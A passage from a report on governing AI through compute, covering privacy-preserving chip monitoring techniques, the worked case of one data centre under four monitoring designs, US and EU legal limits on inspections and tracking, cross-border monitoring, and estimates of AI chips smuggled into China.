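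| Operating statistics | The type of job a lone user runs | Signs of how fast its business is growing | The type of work a military site does |
| Network traffic | The topics of conversations | The model behind its product | The pattern of use of a government service |
| Workload contents | Questions, health records, bank details | Weights, code and training data | Plans and intelligence |

The amount of compute in a training run contains no information about individuals, but a competitor could use it to estimate the cost of building a similar model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that some developers may restrict such details to a select group of employees. O'Gara and colleagues add that fear of leaks alone could make developers work faster to stay ahead of rivals, which would undermine the purpose of the monitoring.

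States have even more to hide. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would presumably have to cover military chips. O'Gara and colleagues worry that any monitoring device on those chips would give spies another way to access them.

Distinguishing these interests matters because a safeguard can protect one and leave another unprotected. For example, exempting home computers from monitoring does not protect a developer's trade secrets, and a confidentiality rule written for developers could stop the public from learning how much data the regulator collects about users.

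### Monitoring fewer chips and collecting fewer facts

The simplest way to protect people's privacy is not to monitor their hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. It also estimates that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost at least $100 million in early 2024. An identity check on customers who buy that much would not affect ordinary people. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that monitoring may only make sense for hardware that could contribute to a catastrophe or threaten national security. For lesser harms, governments could punish the developer afterwards.

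But an exemption for small owners doesn't help people who use someone else's hardware. The question about the rash is processed on the kind of large cluster that every proposal covers, so the rules must also limit what a covered data centre reports.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend disclosing only specified data, to as few people as possible, and ideally with the chip owner's knowledge and consent. They describe secure meters that would count a chip's arithmetic operations and measure how much data it moves. The owner could not reset the meters, and the readings would contain no prompts. A monitor with access to the chip's memory might classify jobs more reliably, but it could also read the prompts and weights stored there. For identity checks, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests relying on information cloud providers already have, such as how many chip-hours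 a customer buys and how the chips are networked.

The weakness of this approach is that several harmless facts can be revealing when combined. A customer's monthly chip-hours might mean little until someone compares them with the date the customer launched a new product.

### Checking data without reading them

Other safeguards let a regulator learn the result of a calculation on private data without seeing the data. They are meant to work like Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog, which can detect explosives in a bag without anyone opening it.

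#### Trusted execution environments

The sealed part of a processor can hide an auditor's test questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the auditor. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers from several countries, the same technology should prevent a cloud provider from learning what a customer runs unless the customer shares an attestation. But an attestation can also cover who is running the job, so a sealed chip could keep every prompt secret and still certify a customer's identity to the government.

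The seal is also imperfect. O'Gara and colleagues report that attackers often exploit the cache, a small, fast memory that the sealed part may share with the rest of the chip. The seal does not protect network traffic either, so an eavesdropper can still measure the length of each piece of the answer as it travels to the user.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, identical except for colour, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that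 the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

A data centre could publish a hash that commits it to its meter readings, then prove mathematically that the readings for each job add up to less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without disclosing any of them. Such proofs usually take far more computation than the calculation they verify, so they are more practical for a sum of meter readings than for an entire training run.

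The proof applies only to the readings that the data centre committed to. If the data centre left out 5,000 chips, the proof would still be valid, but the regulator would draw the wrong conclusion. Someone still has to count the chips and protect the meters.

#### Secure multiparty computation

Some checks need records from several organisations that don't want to show them to one another. Secure multiparty computation lets them calculate a joint result without pooling the records.

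Garfinkel gives the example of someone who robs three banks. The police want to know whose phone was near each bank when it was robbed. Traditionally, they would collect the records of the phone mast nearest each bank, which together cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a name that appears in all three sets. A 2014 paper showed how to find such names without revealing any others, so the police would end up with one or two people's details.

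His other example is tax fraud. If one company reports a purchase and the supposed seller reports no sale, one of them may be cheating. A 2015 paper described a way to find such mismatches without collecting the companies' financial records. Garfinkel believes the Estonian government has used it, but he isn't certain. A chip regulator could use the same idea to compare a manufacturer's sales with data centres' inventories, and learn only the serial numbers that don't match.

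The technique could also catch a developer who splits a training run among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold at each. Suppose companies A, B and C have supplied 4, 3 and 5 units of compute to the same run, where a unit is 10²⁵ FLOP. Each company splits its figure into three random parts that add up to the true number, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | True figure |
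|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | −7 | 2 | 4 |
| Company B | −5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Company C | 1 | 8 | −4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |

Each company adds up the parts it holds and publishes the total. The totals (5, 7 and 0) add up to 12, so the run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeded a limit of 10²⁶. No company has disclosed its own figure. Real systems choose the parts from an enormous range of numbers so that a single part reveals nothing about a company's figure, and they can compare the sum with the limit without publishing the sum.

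The method can't tell whether a company entered a false figure. In this simple version, A and B could also work together, subtract their figures from 12, and learn that C supplied 5. Whoever chooses the question still has a lot of power, because the search for a bank robber would work just as well on three political meetings.

### Deleting records and watching the regulator

A regulator can't leak or misuse records that it has deleted. But if it deletes everything after 90 days, it could miss a training run that lasts longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread evenly over a year would appear as four separate quarters of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator could solve this by keeping one running total for each job and deleting the detailed readings.

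Whoever keeps the records also has to control how staff use them. According to Garfinkel, employees of the US National Security Agency looked up their partners and former partners often enough that the practice got a name, LoveInt. He argues that software is less likely to do this and can log every search more reliably than a person. Software could also blank out names before anyone reads a record. These measures can limit snooping by employees, but they don't protect people from searches that a government orders.

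Outside auditors can check that the regulator follows its own rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends independent inspectors inside the agency, court review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports. Garfinkel describes a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll on using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that an authority is still following an approved procedure without publishing details that would help people evade it. The procedure could still be unfair, so somebody independent has to examine it first. Auditors who examine the underlying records could also leak them.

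### One data centre under four designs

Imagine a law that requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cloud data centre with 40,000 AI chips. A developer uses 33,000 of them for 90 days to train a model without a licence. At the same speed and utilisation as in the earlier calculations, the run comes to 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the threshold. A chatbot company with two million users rents another 5,000 chips. The remaining 2,000 chips serve 500 small customers, including a hospital and the self-employed programmer.

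With **full logs**, the regulator receives every record the data centre and its customers hold. It finds the illegal run, but it also gets the hospital's patient data and the chatbot's conversations. If each user asks ten questions a day, those conversations contain 1.8 billion questions over the 90 days.

If the regulator collects summary statistics, it receives each customer's chip-hours every month. The developer's add up to about 71 million, which is suspicious but not conclusive, because the chips would have exceeded the limit at 40 per cent utilisation but stayed below it, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 35 per cent. The regulator sees no prompts, but it sees how much computing the hospital and the programmer bought. Reporting one combined total for the 500 small customers would help hide what each one bought, though not always. If the total rises by 700 chip-hours in the month the programmer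 joins and nothing else changes, the regulator can still work out her usage.

With attestation, the chips sign a statement that an approved metering program was running and that one job performed 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For every other job, they certify only that it stayed below the limit. The regulator can prove that the one job exceeded the limit without seeing any prompts, but it also learns the exact size of the developer's run, which is a trade secret. If the chips always sign with the same keys, the regulator can link statements from different months to track a customer's activity.

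**A single yes-or-no proof.** The regulator asks whether every run above 10²⁶ FLOP had a licence. The answer is no, but the regulator can't tell from it which of the 502 customers is responsible, so it has to investigate. The law could limit it to opening the record of the job that failed. If the developer had held a licence, the answer would have been yes and the regulator would have learned nothing else about anyone.

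Even this design leaks information if the regulator can ask unlimited questions. It could move the limit up or down after each answer, halving the range of possible sizes each time. Seven questions would place the largest unlicensed run in one of 128 size bands. The law therefore has to specify the question as well as the form of the answer.

| Design | What the regulator learns about chatbot users | What it learns about small customers | Can it prove the breach? | Readiness |
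|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Identities and questions | Everything they ran | Yes | The records exist now |
| Summary statistics | Nothing about individuals | How much they bought | Not near the limit | The records exist now |
| Attestation | Nothing, if the seal holds | That each job was below the limit | Yes | Needs more research at this scale |
| Yes-or-no proof | Nothing | Nothing unless it investigates | Only after investigating | Needs more research |

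The designs that reveal the least are also the least ready, because they rely on meters and proofs that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as still in the research stage.

### Would governments choose the private design?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* supports using compute to govern AI but warns that this could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Computing now plays a part in people's health, politics and social lives, so monitoring it could expose any of these. Large stores of monitoring data would attract criminals and spies. Powerful companies might try to exploit the state's control over compute, and centralised power has often served to suppress dissent.

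Official reviews offer little reassurance about privacy. Bengio and colleagues say that hardware monitoring provides unique ways to see which computations are running "and by whom", though it can't detect every kind of threat and some methods need special hardware. Their 2026 edition doesn't discuss privacy, but it deliberately covers less than the 2025 edition, which did, so the omission isn't evidence that the problem is small.

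Sceptics of compute monitoring point out that nobody has shown that the private design works. Shavit presented his scheme as a set of open problems, and said that it might have to offer weaker guarantees if those problems proved unsolvable. If developers learn to train large models on scattered machines linked over the internet, watching a few big data centres will no longer be enough, and monitoring is likely to spread to more machines and become more intrusive.

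Even if the private design worked, a government would not have to choose it. The sceptics argue that people should judge the system a government would probably build rather than the best one a researcher can imagine. Existing plans offer some support for this. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors look at developers' code and training data, even though Shavit had already proposed a way to avoid that. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much more data than it needs to verify a location.

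The last part of the argument would apply even if the monitoring revealed nothing about anyone. If AI systems come to do much of the thinking that matters, people will need access to them to accomplish almost anything. A government that decides which models may exist could allow only those it likes. The sceptics accept that this power might be necessary to prevent something worse, but they want its supporters to count it as a drawback.

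Supporters can reply that much of the protection doesn't depend on unproven technology. A government can already exempt small owners, take fewer readings, count chips and delete detailed records. In the example, summary statistics would have been enough to single out the developer, and an inspector could then have investigated that one customer. This is a good answer when the threshold is high and a country's companies mostly cooperate. It doesn't help much with a treaty between rivals, who would have reason to distrust each other's summaries.

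Governments and companies also have reasons to want privacy. A state that won't let foreign inspectors see its military data centres might accept a yes-or-no proof of compliance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the "information barriers" designed for nuclear inspections, which confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement and conceal everything else about it. But governments and companies want to protect state and trade secrets. Chatbot users take no part in the negotiations, and a government has no similar reason to hide its citizens' prompts from itself.

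Designers could make it harder to expand the monitoring later. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and having chips accept only updates that several countries have approved. They warn that without strong protections against abuse by governments, plans to monitor AI hardware may fail as the Clipper Chip did. Petrie and colleagues would let users choose which claims their chips verify, though the authorities could also ask for particular claims. Once the chips were in use, these measures would restrain a single government but not a group of governments that all wanted more surveillance. They also can't make anyone adopt a design that protects privacy in the first place.

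O'Gara and colleagues also consider it unclear how much difference hardware monitoring would make to an authoritarian government that already has facial recognition and internet censorship. The difference is probably small where the state can already demand chatbot logs, and larger where the law currently prevents this.

None of these replies deals fully with the power to forbid, and one of O'Gara and colleagues' own privacy measures would increase it. They suggest that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves by refusing forbidden work, so that owners would have less to report. This would protect prompts and trade secrets better than sending records to a regulator, but it would also give whoever writes the rules direct control over what the chips can run. Requiring several parties to approve large training runs would stop any one of them from acting alone. However, as *Computing Power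 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out, it would also give each of them a veto over new technology. A government worried about this could allow chips to report what they do but not to refuse work, and leave penalties to the courts, but some forbidden runs would then finish before anyone could stop them.

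## Legal authority to monitor and inspect objects

A regulator needs legal authority to count chips or read their meters, and an owner who objects can ask a court to limit that authority. No court appears to have ruled on an inspection of an AI data centre, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other things governments have tracked or searched, including drums of chemicals, lobster boats and hotel registers.

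In the United States, most of these cases depend on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and their houses, papers and belongings from unreasonable searches and seizures. A court asks whether the government conducted a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. A reasonable search usually requires a warrant, which a judge must issue beforehand. To get an ordinary criminal warrant, the police must show probable cause (good grounds for expecting to find evidence of a crime) and specify what they will search.

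### When tracking a thing becomes a search

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform, with the seller's consent, because they suspected the buyers of making illegal drugs. They followed the drum to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, since anyone could have watched the car carrying it on public roads.

A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, agents hid a beeper in a can of ether and tracked it for several months. They used the signal to check that the can was inside a private house, and the Court held that this was a search because they could not have seen the can from outside. The beeper also led them to a commercial storage site, but it was too imprecise to show which locker held the ether. The Court found no search there, but said it would have found one if the signal had revealed the locker.

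Pointing a sensor at a home from outside can also count as a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents aimed a thermal imager at a house from across the street and saw that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing cannabis. The Court held that they needed a warrant. It had been more lenient about factories in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), when it let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden AI data centres in satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones. *Dow* seems to allow ordinary photographs. The legality of infrared images is less certain because they show heat from inside the building, but a warehouse gets weaker protection than a home.

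The Court has also ruled on a dog much like the one in Garfinkel's example. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), one trooper wrote a speeding driver a warning while another walked a drug-sniffing dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, which contained marijuana. The Court held that the sniff infringed no legitimate privacy interest, because it could reveal only something that nobody had a right to possess. A government could cite this case in defence of a yes-or-no proof that discloses only illegal training runs. The analogy is imperfect because a run above the limit is legal with a licence, and because the owner has to produce the proof, whereas the driver in *Caballes* had to do nothing.

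In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and tracked it for 28 days. The Court called this a search because the police had physically intruded on his property to get information. Five justices also thought that tracking him for that long invaded his privacy, even on public roads.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which investigators obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to records this revealing.

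The latest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including the suspect. Justice Kagan's majority opinion held that acquiring even a short period of phone-location data is a search. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Three justices dissented.

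The issue was already less pressing for Google's users, because Google has stored this location history on their phones instead of its servers since July 2025. The company told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants.

The reasoning in *Chatrie* depends on people carrying their phones everywhere. A data-centre chip stays in a rack, and a ping places it within about 20 miles at best, much less precisely than the beeper that could not pick out a locker. Checking the chip's location is therefore probably not a search of any individual. Precisely locating a graphics card in someone's bedroom probably would be a search, because it would show what was inside a home.

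It also matters when the tracking feature is added to the chip. In *Jones*, the Court explained that the buyer in *Karo* had accepted the can with the beeper already inside. Someone who buys a chip with a built-in location feature is in a similar position. If a government forced owners to add hardware to chips they already had, the case would be closer to *Jones*. The same would be true if an inspector clamped a probe to a power cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. Whether a compulsory software update counts as a physical intrusion is debatable.

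For power readings, the nearest precedent is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, an Illinois city that ran the local electricity supply, fitted homes with meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that this was a search, because the readings could show what people were doing at home. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted to modernise its grid, not prosecute anyone, but warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change that conclusion. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes a reading every second, and its purpose is to detect violations. A rule that applied it to home computers would be hard to defend, but a company has a weaker claim to privacy in its data centre.

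These cases do not cover many of the chips that the United States most wants to track. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Malaysian company with chips in Malaysia would have little chance of invoking the amendment. The Chip Security Act applies only to exported chips, so it mostly avoids the constitutional question that a domestic registry would raise.

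### Entering a data centre

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how inspectors on site might check that a data centre's total computing power is below the agreed limit and examine records of large training runs. In the most intensive version of these inspections, inspectors stay at the site permanently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras pointed at the chips and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the building.

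An American company can refuse to let government inspectors in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho turned away a workplace-safety inspector, and the Supreme Court backed him. But the Court made the warrant easy to get. The government can show that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one that selects sites at random, and needs no evidence that the business has broken the law. Shavit's inspectors already need random selection to catch hidden training runs, so the same method could satisfy the warrant requirement.

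Courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners have accepted unusually heavy oversight by joining them. Under a test from *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle scrapyard, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- The regulation serves a substantial government interest.
- Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
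- The rules give owners notice and limit the inspectors' discretion, so that they are an adequate substitute for a warrant.

Data centres might not qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the Court emphasised that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

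Lower courts have applied the exception for closely regulated businesses more broadly. *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses*, by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such searches, lists barbershops, funeral homes and taxidermists among the trades these courts have included. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, was more cautious when a Kansas kennel owner challenged a law requiring him to be available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether his business was closely regulated.

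The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the factors that mattered in that case, including the history of warrantless inspections, the extent of regulation, and whether other places regulate the business similarly. All three weigh against warrantless inspection of AI data centres, because they have no such history and the few state laws on frontier AI are new. Supporters of inspection would have to rely on the danger to the public. This argument is stronger for a site that trains frontier models than for one that mostly hosts websites, so a statute covering only large AI clusters would have a better chance in court.

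Congress could avoid the dispute by following *Patel*. The ordinance in that case failed because hotel owners could be penalised for refusing a demand that no neutral official had reviewed. A law on data centres could let the owner ask a judge for a quick review, and let inspectors watch the exits or seal the chip crates during the review. Seals would not stop the owner from deleting records, but inspectors who needed surprise could get a warrant without telling the owner.

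### What the lobster cases mean for chips

Two cases about boats are the closest precedents for a rule requiring businesses to report where their equipment is. Maine requires lobster fishers with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker, which records the boat's position every minute while the boat is in the water, even on personal trips. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). The state had conceded that the tracking was a search, and the fisherman, Frank Thompson, had conceded in the lower court that lobster fishing is closely regulated. The court therefore decided only whether the rule passed the *Burger* test.

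Thompson argued that Maine could have recorded positions less often, or only when he was fishing in federal waters. The First Circuit replied that searching without a warrant has to be necessary, but the method of searching need only be a reasonable way to serve the state's purpose. On this reasoning, a regulator that could track chips without a warrant would have no constitutional duty to choose the least revealing design, and Congress would have to write any such duty into the statute.

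In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), by contrast, the Fifth Circuit set aside a rule requiring hourly tracking of charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico. The court held that the fisheries statute did not authorise the rule, and it found other administrative faults. The equipment cost $3,000, more than a tenth of a typical owner's yearly net income of about $26,000. Owners already had to report their trips, and the government could not identify a single false report. The court also said the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment" but did not decide that point.

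A chip rule would be easier to defend on several of these points. A software ping costs far less than $3,000 per chip and is needed only once a month, while Maine's trackers take about 43,000 readings a month. The government also has evidence that some buyers lie about where their chips are. Even so, the charter-boat case suggests that the Commerce Department would be unwise to require pings under a vague statute, which is one reason for Congress to legislate.

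The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on 5 October 2026, so about 1,200 Maine fishers can be tracked, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The refusal sets no precedent. Critics had urged the justices to take the case. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief from a conservative think tank, argues that *Burger* permits inspections limited in time and place, and that continuous surveillance has no such limits. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* argues that forcing someone to attach a government tracker to his boat is also a seizure, which needs its own justification.

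The Manhattan Institute's argument seems weak against a monthly ping but much stronger against a meter that reports every second. Cato's argument would matter most for rules that add devices to existing chips and, even more, for the toughest audits described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That paper cites a proposal under which inspectors would destroy samples of hardware to test them, and an owner could reasonably demand compensation.

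### Warrants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States already has a law for admitting international inspectors to private businesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets an international body inspect the chemical industry. Congress implemented it in 1998 with an act that reconciles these inspections with the Fourth Amendment.

For a routine inspection of a declared plant, the government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant, similar to the one in *Barlow's*. The convention also allows a "challenge inspection", in which one member accuses another of cheating and names a site, declared or not. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The president can also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention leaves room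 for some of these limits, because it requires a state to give as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches allow.

An AI treaty could copy the system. Inspectors counting chips at declared data centres would need at most an administrative warrant, which a judge would have little reason to refuse. Searching an undeclared warehouse would be harder, because another government's suspicion would not amount to probable cause. Baker and colleagues list evidence that might be enough, such as records from companies that supply data-centre equipment. Secret intelligence would be harder to use, because the state that gathered it might not want to show it to an American judge.

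A weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that a state facing a challenge inspection can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can monitor the exits in the meantime, which would stop an owner from trucking out thousands of chips but not from erasing them. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the criminal-warrant procedure would work in one.

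### Records that cloud providers hold

A regulator who wants to know who used the chips can ask the cloud provider instead of entering the building. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what providers may hand over. In practice, the government needs a warrant for the contents of customers' communications and a court order for most other records, though a subpoena is enough for basic details such as names and payment methods. A provider may not volunteer its customers' records to the government, except in cases such as emergencies. The act long predates cloud computing, and it is debatable which category covers a customer's monthly chip-hours.

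*Chatrie* strengthens the case for protecting chatbot prompts. The Supreme Court compared phone-location history to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. Prompts seem to fit that description, though the Court did not consider them.

Requiring regular reports on all customers is more open to legal challenge than requesting records about one suspect. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb send the city monthly data on its hosts. The judge thought the law probably violated the company's own Fourth Amendment rights, because the city wanted so many records without suspecting anyone in particular. A rule that made cloud providers report every customer's chip-hours would raise a similar problem, but one limited to customers who buy enough compute for a frontier training run would be easier to defend.

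Hans (2018) anticipated the conflict in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*. Hans observes that the exception for regulatory searches seems at first to cover such demands for data, but disputes that it does. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) criticised the White House's AI framework for ignoring constitutional limits on the data that the government can order companies to produce. The commentary points to the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act as a model for Congress. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199, but it did not become law.

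This gap could matter for Fleet Intelligence, through which Nvidia collects operating data as the maker of the chips. A court might decide that Nvidia is not a provider under the 1986 act. Nvidia could then share the data with the government voluntarily, subject to its contracts with customers.

Scholarship on AI inspections themselves is mostly technical. The table therefore applies general US law to a data centre whose owner refuses to cooperate.

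| What the government wants | What it would probably need | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aerial photographs of the site | Nothing | Largely settled by *Dow* |
| To count chips at a declared site | An administrative warrant | Settled for businesses in general |
| To count chips without a warrant | A statute that passes the *Burger* test | Disputed, as no court has called AI closely regulated |
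| Monthly location checks | A clear statute | Disputed, as the boat cases point in different directions |
| Every customer's chip-hours | A narrow statute with review by a judge | Disputed |
| One user's prompts | A criminal warrant | Well supported for emails, untested for prompts |
| To search an undeclared warehouse | A criminal warrant | Settled |

### When a serial number is personal data in Europe

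In the European Union, the question for a registry is whether its entries are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The Court of Justice considered a closely similar question in case C-319/22 (2023), in which a German association of car-parts dealers wanted the lorry maker Scania to supply vehicle identification numbers in a searchable form. Each number identifies a vehicle, but the registration certificate links that number to the owner's name and address.

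The court held that the number is personal data only for someone who has reasonable means of linking it to a person, so it can be personal data for one company and not for another. If the vehicle belongs to a company, the number generally does not identify a person.

A chip's serial number should work in the same way, though this is an inference from a settled rule. An entry showing that a German company owns a chip in Frankfurt is not personal data, but the name of the employee to contact about it is. If Anna Weber owns the chip and keeps it at home, the registry's operator can identify her, so the serial number is personal data for the operator. A researcher who receives a list of serial numbers and has no realistic way of getting the owners' names does not hold personal data.

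The GDPR would not forbid a chip registry. In the Scania case, the court held that a legal duty to supply vehicle identification numbers could justify supplying them. A law creating a chip registry could provide the same justification, but the operator would have to use the data only for stated purposes, collect no more than it needed and delete entries when they were no longer needed. A registration threshold high enough to leave out individuals would avoid most of these duties.

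The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models, but gives it no express power to enter their data centres. The Commission can enter companies' premises in competition cases. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission can do this without a judge's prior approval, since the company can challenge the inspection afterwards. But the court annulled two of the inspections in that case because the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a suspicion that the inspection order did not cover. An inspector sent to count AI chips would face the same objection if officials had also briefed them to look for tax fraud.

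### Monitoring chips in another country

Under international law, a state may not send officials to enforce its rules in another country without that country's consent. The United States therefore controls exported chips mainly through conditions on the sale. Buyers agree to report on the chips and allow visits, and the United States may block further sales to those who break the agreement.

Site visits still need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents American officials from checking a buyer for 60 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security can put the buyer on a list that restricts its purchases. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to a stricter list. This puts pressure on the foreign government by penalising its companies, but it doesn't give inspectors access to the site. Some host governments also act under their own laws.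 In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips.

Pinging a chip in another country does not require sending anyone there. If the chip's owner has agreed to the ping, it is unlikely to violate the host country's sovereignty, since it resembles ordinary internet traffic. Without that agreement, the law is less clear, because states disagree about when remote access to a computer in another country breaks international law. A command that shut the chip down would be much more likely to break international law, because it would disable equipment on foreign territory.

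European privacy law may also restrict what owners can report. The GDPR limits transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, and a foreign order alone does not justify a transfer. These limits would rarely affect a list of a company's chips, but they could affect records of the individuals who rented them.

China objects to tracking functions built into chips. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and ordered Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and provide evidence. It published no proof of a backdoor.

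The dispute is partly about trust, but Chinese law is a more practical obstacle. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese owner who sent the US government a signed inventory could plausibly violate Article 36. It is less clear whether a chip's automatic reply to a ping counts as data stored in China. If Beijing decided that it does, an owner would have to choose between breaking Chinese law and breaching the conditions of an American licence.

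The United States has raised a similar objection to Chinese products. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned certain Chinese software and hardware from connected cars, partly because a foreign government might use them to collect location data or control vehicles remotely. Neither government is likely to accept a tracking system that only the other controls.

China's position does not rule out inspections under a treaty. China has admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, on terms that also apply to other members. A chip treaty on similar terms would give inspectors the host's consent in advance. The two governments would still have to agree on who runs the servers for the ping and who can inspect the chip's code.

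## Smuggled chips, hidden data centres and falling compute needs

Legal authority to inspect AI hardware is of little use if inspectors don't know where it is. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips beyond the reach of American officials, and a government planning a forbidden training run might build a data centre without declaring it. Finding the chips may also matter less over time, because developers need fewer of them each year to build a model of a given ability.

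### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central estimate is 466,000 chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate in that unit is 660,000, because many smuggled chips are faster than an H100.

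Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with reports of chips leaving legal channels. Indictments and news investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because detection rates are about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Other things being equal, the lowest rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest.

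Epoch AI also estimated how many chips were on sale in China, where selling them is legal. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values from those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total number smuggled to about 146,000.

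The think tank CNAS (2025) had made a similar estimate for 2024. It found that online sellers who disclosed their stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
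| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 chips | 191,000 to 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share evidence. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

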